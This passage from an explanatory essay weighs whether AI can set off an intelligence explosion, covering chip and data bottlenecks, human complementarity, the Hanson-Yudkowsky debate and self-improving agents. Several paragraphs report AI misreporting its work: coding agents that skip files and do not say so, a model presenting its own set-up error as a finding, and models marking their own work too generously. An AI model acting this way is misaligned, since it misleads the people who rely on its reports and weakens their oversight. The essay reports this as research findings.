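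Choosing experiments better has a similar limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers in 64 per cent of cases in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. Better decisions could save a lot of compute. But if one experiment in twenty now leads to an improvement, even perfect choices of which to run could raise the yield only twentyfold, unless the ideas also got better. Researchers could save more compute by stopping hopeless runs early and making their code more efficient, but those savings are limited too.

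#### How far to trust the formula

Davidson also objects to how far people extrapolate the formula. Economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by a factor of thousands or millions, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. He adds that estimates covering longer periods tend to be closer to 1. Charles Jones has suggested that this is because businesses need time to find production methods suited to a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

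He is right that washing-machine factories are a poor guide to AI research. But if the formula is unreliable over such a range, the true ceiling could be either lower or higher than it implies. And however quickly AI researchers reorganise a laboratory, they can only adopt a way of working that needs few chips if one exists.

Davidson says the usual estimates imply that with unlimited AI labour and today's chips, software progress could become between 2 and 100 times as fast. He finds a limit below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30, partly because the formula includes the number of researchers but not their quality. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their level of the field were as good as a company's top employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. Quality probably matters a great deal, but eight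 guesses are weak evidence that it would overcome a bottleneck.

His preferred range for σ is about 0.83 to 1. At those values, 1,000 times the labour raises research effort 10- to 32-fold, and 100,000 times the labour raises it 20- to 316-fold. Scarce chips would therefore do little to stop an explosion from starting but could end it after a while. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40 per cent. That estimate does not cover much smaller gains, which could still leave people far behind.

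The companies could reduce the uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much each group discovers. They also want to test whether methods that work in small models keep working in large ones, though only a few companies could afford the largest tests. As a much cheaper first step, Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

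### Experiments that take time

More chips can't remove every delay. As Trammell points out, training a model is partly a series of calculations, each of which depends on the one before. A company with more chips can run more experiments side by side, but it needs faster chips or better methods to shorten any one of them. It also couldn't try every possible model at once and keep the best, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion adjustable numbers could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models.

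People were arguing about such limits long before language models. The futurist Anders Sandberg once asked a mailing list what would most limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself, and suggested seven candidates. Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel responded to all seven in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). They assumed that someone had already built a human-level system able to understand its own design, and they defined an explosion as a rise to about 100 or 1,000 times the human level.

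| Sandberg's candidates | Loosemore and Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and investment | Governments and companies would pour money into such a system |
| Gathering information by experiment | More intelligent researchers would find faster experiments |
| Software complexity | The system could move to faster hardware instead |
| Hardware | A shortage would slow only the early stages |
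| Bandwidth | Researchers can divide the work into parts that need little communication |
| Delays from the speed of light | Electronics could outrun neurons 1,000-fold before these mattered |

They were right about investment. Research on general AI was short of money when they wrote, but Chan and colleagues report that companies now spend a larger share of American output on AI than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined.

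Their answer on hardware has held up less well. They worried that the first human-level system might need a supercomputer, and that people could build perhaps hundreds of these in a couple of years, but not a million. Instead, companies use enormous numbers of chips to train a model and can then run a great many copies of it. The shortage is now in chips for training and testing new models. Turning to faster hardware when software progress is difficult is also a poor solution, because a development cycle can take days for software but takes many months or years for hardware.

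Loosemore and Goertzel observed that companies complained about the cost of scientists, not the slowness of nature. They thought it would be a strange coincidence if research had reached the limits of scientific talent and experimental speed at the same time, so they expected extra scientists to find quicker ways to run experiments. That is plausible for many laboratory techniques. But a company that can buy both scientists and equipment keeps buying each until another dollar brings the same progress from either, so it is normal for both to be scarce at once. Some delays also don't depend on talent. Loosemore and Goertzel imagined a system that could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day, but the best-known test of Einstein's general theory had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919.

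Slow physical experiments are less of an obstacle to the software loop than to the stages that follow it. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, where a system can change a program and measure the result at once. Chan and colleagues expect fields such as biology to depend more on slow, noisy or expensive feedback from the real world.

Data is somewhere in between. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. This matters more if, as Epoch AI suggests, most software progress is really progress in data quality. Filtering existing text better would probably bring a one-off gain, but Cunningham and colleagues think companies may be able to keep increasing the supply of practice tasks, especially if AI systems learn to design them.

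### When AI revenue buys more chips

The stock of chips, treated as fixed so far, is actually growing very fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. They describe an economic feedback loop behind this growth, in which more capable AI earns more money, the money buys more chips and data, and these make AI more capable again. The loop can operate within a single company or across the whole economy.

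In their model, the condition for progress to keep speeding up is that three strengths add up to more than 1:

- the software loop, in which better algorithms make AI better at finding algorithms;
- the loop in which revenue buys compute and data for training;
- the loop in which revenue buys compute for running experiments and AI researchers.

With invented numbers, a software loop with a strength of 0.6 would fade out if it ran alone. If the training loop added 0.25 and the research loop 0.2, the total would be 1.05, and progress would accelerate. A compute bottleneck that stopped a software-only explosion might therefore not stop a wider one. That explosion would be slower and easier to see, because people would have to build factories, power stations and data centres for it.

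The economic loop is already running, but it depends heavily on investors. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and faster at some companies, but that outside investment still pays for most of their spending. Investors may be right about future profits, but if they lost confidence, the supply of new chips could slow even if the models were no worse. The loop through the wider economy looks weak so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

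More money doesn't guarantee more computing power, either. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and companies may also run short of electricity. If spending on AI kept growing at its present pace, it would soon exceed what the economy produces. Spending that started at 1 per cent of world output and tripled every year would pass today's world output in a little over four years. The tripling would have to stop before then unless AI made the rest of the economy grow at a similar pace.

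## Whether people remain useful partners to more capable machines

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI agents may lack the "taste" that some parts of research require, in which case the people who have it would be a bottleneck. A laboratory can order more chips, but it may have only a few people who are good at choosing experiments, and training another takes years.

People and more capable machines might advance together for three separate reasons. Machines may be unable to do some of the work. They may do all of it better than people but leave some to people because the machines have more valuable work to do. Or people and machines may together make discoveries that neither would make alone. Each reason leads to a different prediction about how fast research would go and what people would earn.

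### A tenth of the work at the old speed

Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, and that AI learns to do all of it except for ten days of choosing and judging, which people still do as slowly as before. Even if the AI finishes its part instantly, the project takes ten days, so research speeds up at most 10-fold. If the human part takes only one day, the limit is 100-fold. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law:

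speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the human part's share of the original time, and s is how many times faster AI does everything else.

| Human share of the original time | AI does the rest 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

When the human share is 10 per cent, making the AI 100 times faster instead of 10 times faster doesn't even double the overall speed. Hiring more people helps only partly. A laboratory with twice as many people can run twice as many projects, but each one still takes at least ten days, which matters if the next project depends on its result. (The formula is the same as the one for scarce chips when σ is 0.5, with people as the fixed input instead of compute.)

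These limits would slow an explosion, but people could still end up far behind. At the 100-fold limit, one year would bring a century of research at the old speed. Progress would stay close to its present pace only if people kept doing a large share of the work. If each doubling of METR's time horizon automates 60 per cent of the remaining human work, as Tadepalli estimated, each doubling also multiplies the limit by 2.5. A twofold limit would then rise to about 31-fold after three doublings, which take about 13 months at the pace since 2023. The last few tasks may take much longer to automate, since they are likely to be the hardest for machines.

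The formula also assumes that people work at a constant speed. AI tools could help them do their part faster, for example by summarising results. But someone who has to check a thousand times as many results, some with errors that are hard to spot, may need more time than before.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, tested how much of their own work they could hand over to AI. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much information as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

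In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when a careful researcher would first have suspected the set-up.

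Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65 per cent doesn't mean that AI can do 65 per cent of the job. How much time the AI saves depends on how long it takes to find and fix the faults. If a person would need eight hours to write a report and needs six to repair the AI's version, the AI has saved only a quarter of the time.

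Six newer models took the test in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to doubt any plan to replace human reviewers with more AI.

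Even so, the human share is shrinking. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in less than a month. Two Claude models matched an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. Hong and colleagues had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch has since partly automated that step in its daily work.

Paid freelance work shows a similar trend. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges find an AI agent's work on a real project at least as good as a paid professional's. The projects include architecture, animation and data analysis. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of them. Newer models do substantially better, and the Center describes the rate as "rapidly increasing".

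The most relevant test for the feedback loop is whether AI can produce new ideas in AI research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15 per cent of its gains, even though they ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The test covered only one technique, and most human researchers would probably not have matched it either. But companies would need ideas of this quality to do without their best people.

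People may also have to check whether agents did the work they say they did. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user. When agents left files unopened without saying so, they missed planted defects almost twice as often as when they opened every file. Checking for this gives human reviewers useful work for now, but that work may not last, because an ordinary program can check which files an agent has opened.

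Epoch's results are good evidence that people still had a substantial share of the work in late 2026, particularly in judging what matters. But the results come from a few tasks at one organisation, whose staff were in effect grading models that might replace them. The models were also allowed only one attempt, without help, which makes them look less useful than they are, since most people who work with AI correct it as they go.

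### A person's hour for ten cents

Even if machines became better than people at every task, people could still have useful work to do. Economists explain this with comparative advantage, an idea they usually apply to trade between countries. Suppose a laboratory needs both analyses and reviews of analyses, and machines and people produce work of equal quality but at different speeds.

| | Analyses per hour | Reviews per hour | Analyses given up for each review |
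|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a machine is 100 times as fast as a person at analysis but only 10 times as fast at reviewing. In the time each takes to do one review, the machine could do ten analyses and the person only one, so the person should review. Say a laboratory has an hour of each one's time and needs ten reviews, and the person can do one review or one analysis in that hour. If the machine does all the reviews, it has no time left, and the person adds one analysis. If the person does one of the reviews, the machine finishes the other nine in 54 minutes and uses the last six to produce ten analyses, so the laboratory gets ten analyses instead of one.

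This reasoning is correct however fast the machine is, but it doesn't show whether anyone could live on the pay. The person's hour of review saved six minutes of machine time. If a machine-hour costs $1, those six minutes cost 10 cents, so no employer would pay more than 10 cents for the review. An hour of human analysis would be worth only one cent, so review is still the person's best available job.

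But if the machine has to spend more than six minutes explaining the task to a person and checking the result, the laboratory does better without the person, even if they work for free.

The value of the person's hour therefore depends on the price of machine time. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI at a given level of performance is falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, the 10 cents would fall below one cent in a year. Companies may instead spend the savings on better models whose hourly price doesn't fall. But a better model would probably do more reviews in an hour, which would also lower the value of the person's hour.

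Someone who expects comparative advantage to protect wages has to argue that machine time will stay scarce. If companies wanted AI so badly that a machine-hour cost $1,000, the person's review would be worth up to $100. A chip shortage could produce such prices for a while. But the supply is growing quickly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents in the near future if they run on cheap models. Wages would depend on whether demand for machine work grew faster than the supply.

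Faster machines can raise people's pay for work that only people can do. If 100 machine-made analyses are worthless until they are reviewed, and only a person can review them, then faster machines make an hour of that person's time more valuable. People who do the last unautomated tasks could earn a great deal until machines can do those tasks too. Their pay would then fall to the price of a few minutes of machine time.

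### Co-improvement

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, AI researchers at Meta, want developers to aim deliberately for partnership. They define co-improvement as a collaboration in which people make AI more capable while AI improves human understanding and research. People and AI would choose problems, design benchmarks, design and run experiments, and analyse the errors together. They call the aim co-superintelligence, in which people also gain abilities beyond their present ones.

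Weston and Foerster argue that building AI to work with human researchers would be faster than building AI that improves itself alone. Large advances in AI have usually needed new data and new methods together. The ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, for instance, came before AlexNet, the neural network that learned from it so successfully. Researchers found such combinations after a lot of effort and many dead ends, and today's AI isn't mature enough to find the next ones by itself. Weston and Foerster also note that models became much better at coding once developers concentrated on it. They propose doing the same for research collaboration, with benchmarks that measure how well a model works with a human researcher.

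They argue that collaboration is safer because people who take part in every step have more chances to notice problems and change direction. A system working alone on "solving AI" might pursue a version of that goal that leaves out human needs.

The argument about speed fits the evidence from 2026 fairly well. Models are strong at coding but weak at choosing and interpreting experiments, which people can do. But the paper proposes co-improvement without testing it, and its main claim about speed holds only for a time. Weston and Foerster expect AI eventually to surpass people "in all task metrics, and by a large margin", and they expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. From then on, the work done by people would slow the research down. If that work still took a tenth of the original time, research could go at most ten times as fast as before,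 while a rival laboratory without people would have no such limit.

They nevertheless want people to remain "always a necessary" part of scientific, economic and other decisions. If machines did every task better, people would be necessary only where laws, agreements or customs made them so. That may be a good reason to have such rules, but people would then have to choose and defend complementarity rather than rely on the machines' weaknesses to preserve it.

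### Human-computer teams in chess

Chess is the best-known example of people working with machines that had overtaken them. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult a computer. People later called a team of a person and a computer a centaur. In 2005, two amateurs who were expert at using chess software won the first big "freestyle" tournament, which was open to any combination of people and computers. Their win surprised those who had expected the grandmasters to dominate.

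It is less clear that the teams played better than computers alone. The University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a stronger program from 2013 to compare 850 performances by entrants in the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 with 849 by computers from the same years. The freestyle players took 42 of the top 50 places for how often their moves matched the stronger program's, but they did slightly worse than the computers on the average size of their mistakes. Mistake size is probably the better measure, because a position often has several equally good moves.

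By 2017 a program playing alone could win a large freestyle chess tournament, with the best human-computer team in third place. The human contribution had largely been to decide which program to trust when two disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes how that job disappeared. For years the programs were so strong that choosing between them no longer helped. The choice mattered again when very different kinds of program appeared, but researchers at Google DeepMind then built a system that combined up to ten of them and made the choice itself. It played better than DeepMind's AlphaZero did alone.

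People still play correspondence chess, where the rules allow computers and a player can think about a move for days. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports on a world championship that lasted more than two years. Leaving aside one player's forfeited games and an apparent clerical error, 120 games produced a single decisive result. The champion, Jon Edwards, spent thousands of hours trying to win one game but drew it.

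Some players think people still matter. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* describes research into openings as a joint effort of person and program. In *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong suggests, with "low confidence", that people help by choosing which lines the program analyses. This is plausible, because no computer can search every possible game. But so few games are decisive that it is very hard to tell a player who adds a little from one who adds nothing.

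Chess shows that people can stay useful after machines overtake them. Programs had clearly passed the best human players by the late 2000s, yet a team of people and programs still came third in 2017. If AI research followed the same course, human researchers might remain useful partners for about ten years after AI surpassed them. AI is improving much faster than chess programs did, which could shorten that period. But it could also last longer, because research is more open-ended than chess. Chess has fixed rules, and good play by both sides seems to end in a draw, so a human partner soon has nothing left to add. Research has no such limit, and someone has to decide what is worth discovering.

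### When the partner makes things worse

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on human-AI teams in other fields. On average, the teams did significantly worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

A capable person can lower the quality of an AI system's answers by checking them. Suppose the AI gets 900 out of 1,000 cases right and a person checks them all. The person corrects 60 of the 100 mistakes but also overrules one in ten of the correct answers, or 90. Together they get 870 right, 30 fewer than the AI alone. The person's task becomes harder as the AI becomes more accurate. If the AI gets 990 cases right, even someone who corrects all ten mistakes makes the results worse by overruling more than ten correct answers, or about 1 per cent of them.

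According to MIT Sloan, teams of people and AI had better prospects in tasks where people already outperformed the AI, and in creating content. Tasks where people outperform AI will become rarer as AI improves. The finding about content gives some support to co-improvement, because research includes a lot of creative work, but research also includes many decisions about what to try and what to believe.

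These results are dated, because Vaccaro and colleagues looked for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, when few people had worked with a language model for long. Current models can discuss a problem, answer objections and revise their work, which may make them better partners, though they may also need a partner less. The tests from 2026 don't settle this, because Epoch AI, Owen and Bye, and the Remote Labor Index all measured AI working alone. They show what AI still does badly, but to learn whether its researchers improve the results, a company would have to compare AI alone, people alone and the two together on the same research problems.

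### Being useful, being paid and having a say

The main objection is that complementarity lasts only while the human share of the work can't be automated. The record so far supports this objection. In chess, choosing between programs was a human skill until a program took it over, and the human part of Epoch's chart-making task was also automated while the test was still in use. Complementarity also guarantees much less than people may hope for. A useful worker can still earn only 10 cents an hour, and even a well-paid one can have no say in what the laboratory builds, which is especially likely if thousands of others could do the same job.

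Defenders can answer that customers will always want a person to do some work, however cheap machines become. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for well over a decade, yet people still hold a human world championship and write about the games. Customers may also prefer a person for some care, teaching and religious work. But this answer only addresses employment. Machines could still do all the research in a world with many human chess players and nurses, and the customers would need an income from somewhere.

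A second answer is that automation creates new tasks. When AI does Epoch's work, someone has to decide what counts as good enough. Epoch's staff graded the November results by hand, a job nobody had ten years ago. Freestyle chess also created a new skill, but programs caught up with it in little more than a decade. New tasks help people only as long as people learn them faster than machines do, and a machine that can learn any task as quickly as a person would take the new ones too.

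Defenders also point to local knowledge, such as what a particular customer dislikes or why a colleague abandoned an earlier project. A newcomer lacks this knowledge, however intelligent. Epoch's test gives this argument only limited support. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even with many examples of Epoch's graphic style, so missing information was not the whole problem. Companies can also record more of what their staff know if they have a strong enough reason to.

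People's knowledge of what they want is a kind of local knowledge that would be hard to replace. Even a far more capable machine would have to learn it from them, by asking or by watching what they do. That makes people a lasting source of information, but they might still have very little power. For example, people who answer an opinion poll supply information that nobody else can, but whoever commissioned the poll decides what to do with the answers.

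A law can also keep people involved in decisions. Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much such a rule would slow research. If human approval took 1 per cent of the time a project used to need, research could still go up to 100 times as fast as before. A government could therefore require people to approve each important step and still allow very rapid progress. It would have more trouble dealing with laboratories in countries without such a rule.

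## Whether a system can redesign what makes it intelligent

Even with plenty of chips and no need for human help, an AI system might be unable to improve whatever makes it intelligent. This reply to Good concerns the internal design of a single system. If intelligence comes mostly from a compact design, such as a learning method that fits on a few pages, then a system that found a better design could become better at everything at once. But if intelligence comes mostly from a vast stock of learned facts, skills and habits, the system has no single thing to rewrite and has to build up that stock piece by piece.

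### A few deep insights or many small ones

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in a long series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky's case rested on the claim that an AI system, unlike a person, could improve its own mental algorithms. Suppose someone asks a system to write a better algorithm for storing its memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, but if the system succeeds, it can install the new algorithm in itself and tackle the next problem with a better memory.

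He cited the small step from ape to human as evidence for the power of design, as he did later in his exchange with Christiano. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times, yet humans can do vastly more than apes.

Hanson thought most of the difference came from culture. Once people had language, each generation could pass on what it had learned, and the stock of knowledge grew. He argued that ordinary people would still outcompete a group of people with better brains who were left isolated in a forest. Yudkowsky answered that animals without the human design can't accumulate such knowledge.

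Both could be right about the past, since a small change in design may have made culture possible, and culture may then have produced most of the gain in human ability. If so, the ape comparison is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because a system that can learn from human culture already has the ability that change gave humans, and the next change in design might add much less.

Hanson also compared minds to cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, but nobody fully understands why it works so well. We don't expect a genius to discover a deep theory of cities and use it to design a city that is suddenly far better than all the others, because a good city depends on getting a great many details right. He thought minds were similar, with parts that depend on each other too intricately for a grand redesign. The comparison is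 weakest on testing, because an AI company can train a hundred small models to see which works best, and a planner can't do the same with cities.

### What language models showed

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a forum post from about fifteen years after the debate began, compares the two men's predictions with what happened.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is entering knowledge by hand a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Language models overtook it at nearly everything |
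| How much does computing power matter? | Much less than algorithms | A great deal | The computing power in training runs doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020 |
| Can a good design do without human knowledge? | Largely | No | A Go program could, but language models learn from human writing |
| How many insights does human-level AI need? | About ten, perhaps only one or two | Many, most of them small | Mostly small improvements |

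In the Cyc project, Douglas Lenat's team entered common-sense facts by hand in a logical language. Lenat hoped the system would eventually have enough knowledge to read and learn for itself. Yudkowsky proposed a test in which every English word in a system is replaced with a random string to see what the system can still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but Cyc would turn out to have almost no knowledge of the world. Hanson objected that random strings would ruin a person's conversation too. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc but badly wrong about hardware, since he guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as clever as a person's.

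The post gives Hanson a slight advantage overall. Its verdict on the number of insights is the least secure, because it relies partly on a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. Epoch AI's suggestion that a handful of innovations account for much of the gain in efficiency is evidence against that verdict. Yudkowsky has since said that he expected simple designs to generalise widely, as GPT-3 did, but the post found no clear prediction of this in the debate.

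The program that defines a transformer language model fits on a few pages, so an AI system can easily rewrite it. But what the model has learned is spread over billions or trillions of numbers, which nobody knows how to edit by hand. A new design therefore starts with none of this learned content and needs training before it is useful.

People disagree about the brain in a similar way. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an online essay, contrasts the view that evolution built the brain as a messy collection of special mechanisms with the view that the cortex runs one general learning algorithm. The second view would make the brain rather like a language model. It would also partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson, since the algorithm would be compact but nearly everything an adult knows would be learned content.

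### Chollet's brain in an octopus

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, went further than Hanson in an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and a set of problems. A human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human contact don't develop human intelligence. Improving the brain alone would be like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. Chollet also observed that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world. He wrote that no individual can build an AI more intelligent than a person, although civilisation may, and concluded that no individual AI could design a greater one either.

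Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked. Chollet had cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, and had inferred that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky replied with an example about coins. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is ideal for one coin and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession starts at 50 per cent and adjusts as the tosses come in. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a chance of about two-thirds. It soon does almost as well as the fixed rule on the coin that rule suits best, and it works for other coins too. A person is more general still, and would notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. None of them beats chance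 across all conceivable sequences, but the real world is full of patterns, so one mind can be more general than another there.

This answers the theorem completely. Yudkowsky's question about chimpanzees is nearly as good. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies and surroundings, and the cleverest of them have little power over the world, yet humans still became far more capable.

He was also right that needing some experience is different from needing a lot. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself for three days, without any human games, and surpassed everything people had worked out over centuries. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft, a game with hidden information and far more complicated situations, began by learning from human games.

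Later events partly supported both Yudkowsky and Chollet on culture. Yudkowsky asked why an AI shouldn't "eat the Internet", and companies have since trained models on a large share of it. The models needed human culture, as Chollet would expect, but they absorbed it in months, while a person takes decades to absorb a tiny fraction. But a system that has already learned most of what people have written can't repeat that gain and has to get new knowledge elsewhere.

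In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things like tools. Human intelligence has changed little, so most of what people have gained over their ancestors must be techne. This counts against the idea that a cleverer mind automatically has more power. The objection is weaker for AI than for a lone genius, because a company can connect an AI system to existing tools on the day it is released.

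Chollet's weakest claim was that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster but who could use only ordinary computers. He guessed that progress might be 50 times faster, since they would have to choose smaller and quicker experiments. Even if that guess is wrong, it is hard to believe that such researchers would make no difference.

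### What a system can change, and what it costs

Today's systems can already change much about themselves. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides an AI agent into a model and a harness, or scaffold. It calls whatever proposes, tests and applies changes the improver. In most current systems the improver stays the same while the rest gets better.

| What the system changes | How | What it takes to test a change |
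|---|---|---|
| Its answer to one task | It criticises and revises a draft | Another look at the draft, and nothing lasts |
| Its memory | It keeps notes on what worked | A few more tasks |
| Its scaffold | It rewrites its own instructions, tools and code | A run through a set of benchmark tasks |
| A finished model | It trains further on its own successful attempts | Some extra training |
| The successor's data, training code or design | It changes how the next model will learn | A training run from scratch, at least on a small scale |

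*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes Recuris, a system that can change itself in a narrow way. It can improve how it manages its memory, but the model and the improvement procedure stay fixed.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports an experiment that went further, in which an agent for machine-learning research rewrote its own scaffold for eight days. It proposed 99 new versions, and the experimenters' procedure accepted the seven that improved its grade. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of an agent designed by people. Two more runs also improved the grade, but with only two and four accepted versions. The procedure chose versions by this same grade, so the rise alone doesn't show that the agent would do better on other kinds of task.

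Proposals in the main run took about two hours on average. If each had needed a three-month training run, trying all 99 one after another would have taken the agent almost 25 years. A company would use smaller models and test many ideas at once, but the difference in time explains why systems that improve themselves mostly work on their scaffolds.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a method that aims to reduce the computing power needed to test changes to training. A second model predicts how much each proposed change would help, and the researchers check its predictions against a small number of real training runs. This could save a lot of computing power on familiar kinds of ideas, but the predictions are likely to be worst for a new design, which is the kind of change Yudkowsky's argument depends on most.

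### Rewards that a computer can check

Training a system on its own attempts requires a way to judge which ones were good. In mathematics this can be very simple. As *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) explains, the model gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. The same method works for programs, since a computer can run and test them. No person has to read the attempts, so the model can practise on a huge scale.

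Such rewards have limits even where they exist. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) explains that a model learns nothing from a problem so hard that every attempt scores 0. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has only a 6 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Researchers get round this by giving the model hints or easier versions first, but somebody or something has to supply them.

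A reward for the right answer also provides little information about how to reach it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes an agent that answered questions by searching for information. Rewarded only for correct answers, the agent improved until about step 2,000 and then stopped, still behind a smaller published agent. The reward gave no guidance on when to search again or when the agent had enough evidence, so training mostly reinforced habits the model already had.

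Many tasks have no such check. No program can tell whether an essay is insightful or whether a research plan is worth a year's work. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found little sign that practice on mathematics improves how well models do such tasks. On a test of open-ended requests, models trained with automatic checking scored 30 to 35, and using 46 times as many checkable questions didn't help. A model trained on chat requests, with a second model scoring the quality of its answers, got 61. The experiments used small models, so the largest ones might carry over more of what they learn to other tasks.

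A system could also mark its own work. One method asks the model the same question many times and treats its most common answer as correct. This works very well if the model is right 60 per cent of the time and its wrong answers vary. But if it is right 30 per cent of the time and gives the same wrong answer 50 per cent of the time, training will teach it the wrong answer. Models can also mark themselves too generously. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) found that they did so unless the researchers took steps to prevent it. In the same paper, checklists that break a vague task into smaller requirements worked better, and raised scores on a test of following instructions by up to 11 points.

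Another idea is to turn the task into a game. In *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026), a program secretly makes one player a spy. Players earn higher rewards for attracting fewer votes of suspicion, and also earn rewards for finding the spy. Because the program knows who the spy is, it can check the result without a judge. This extends automatic checking to tasks such as creative writing, but it rewards success at the game, and a text that reveals nothing about its author may still be dull.

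For these reasons, ability may level off where nobody can check the results. A model that can't tell a good research plan from a slightly better one can't practise making better ones on its own. It could still learn from people who can tell the difference, but only up to their level. It could also learn by carrying out the plans, but that may take months.

### Fast progress in one part

Cunningham and colleagues included this unevenness in their model of the feedback loop, in which only narrow capabilities help improve algorithms. A worked example shows how large the gap between narrow and broad capabilities could become.

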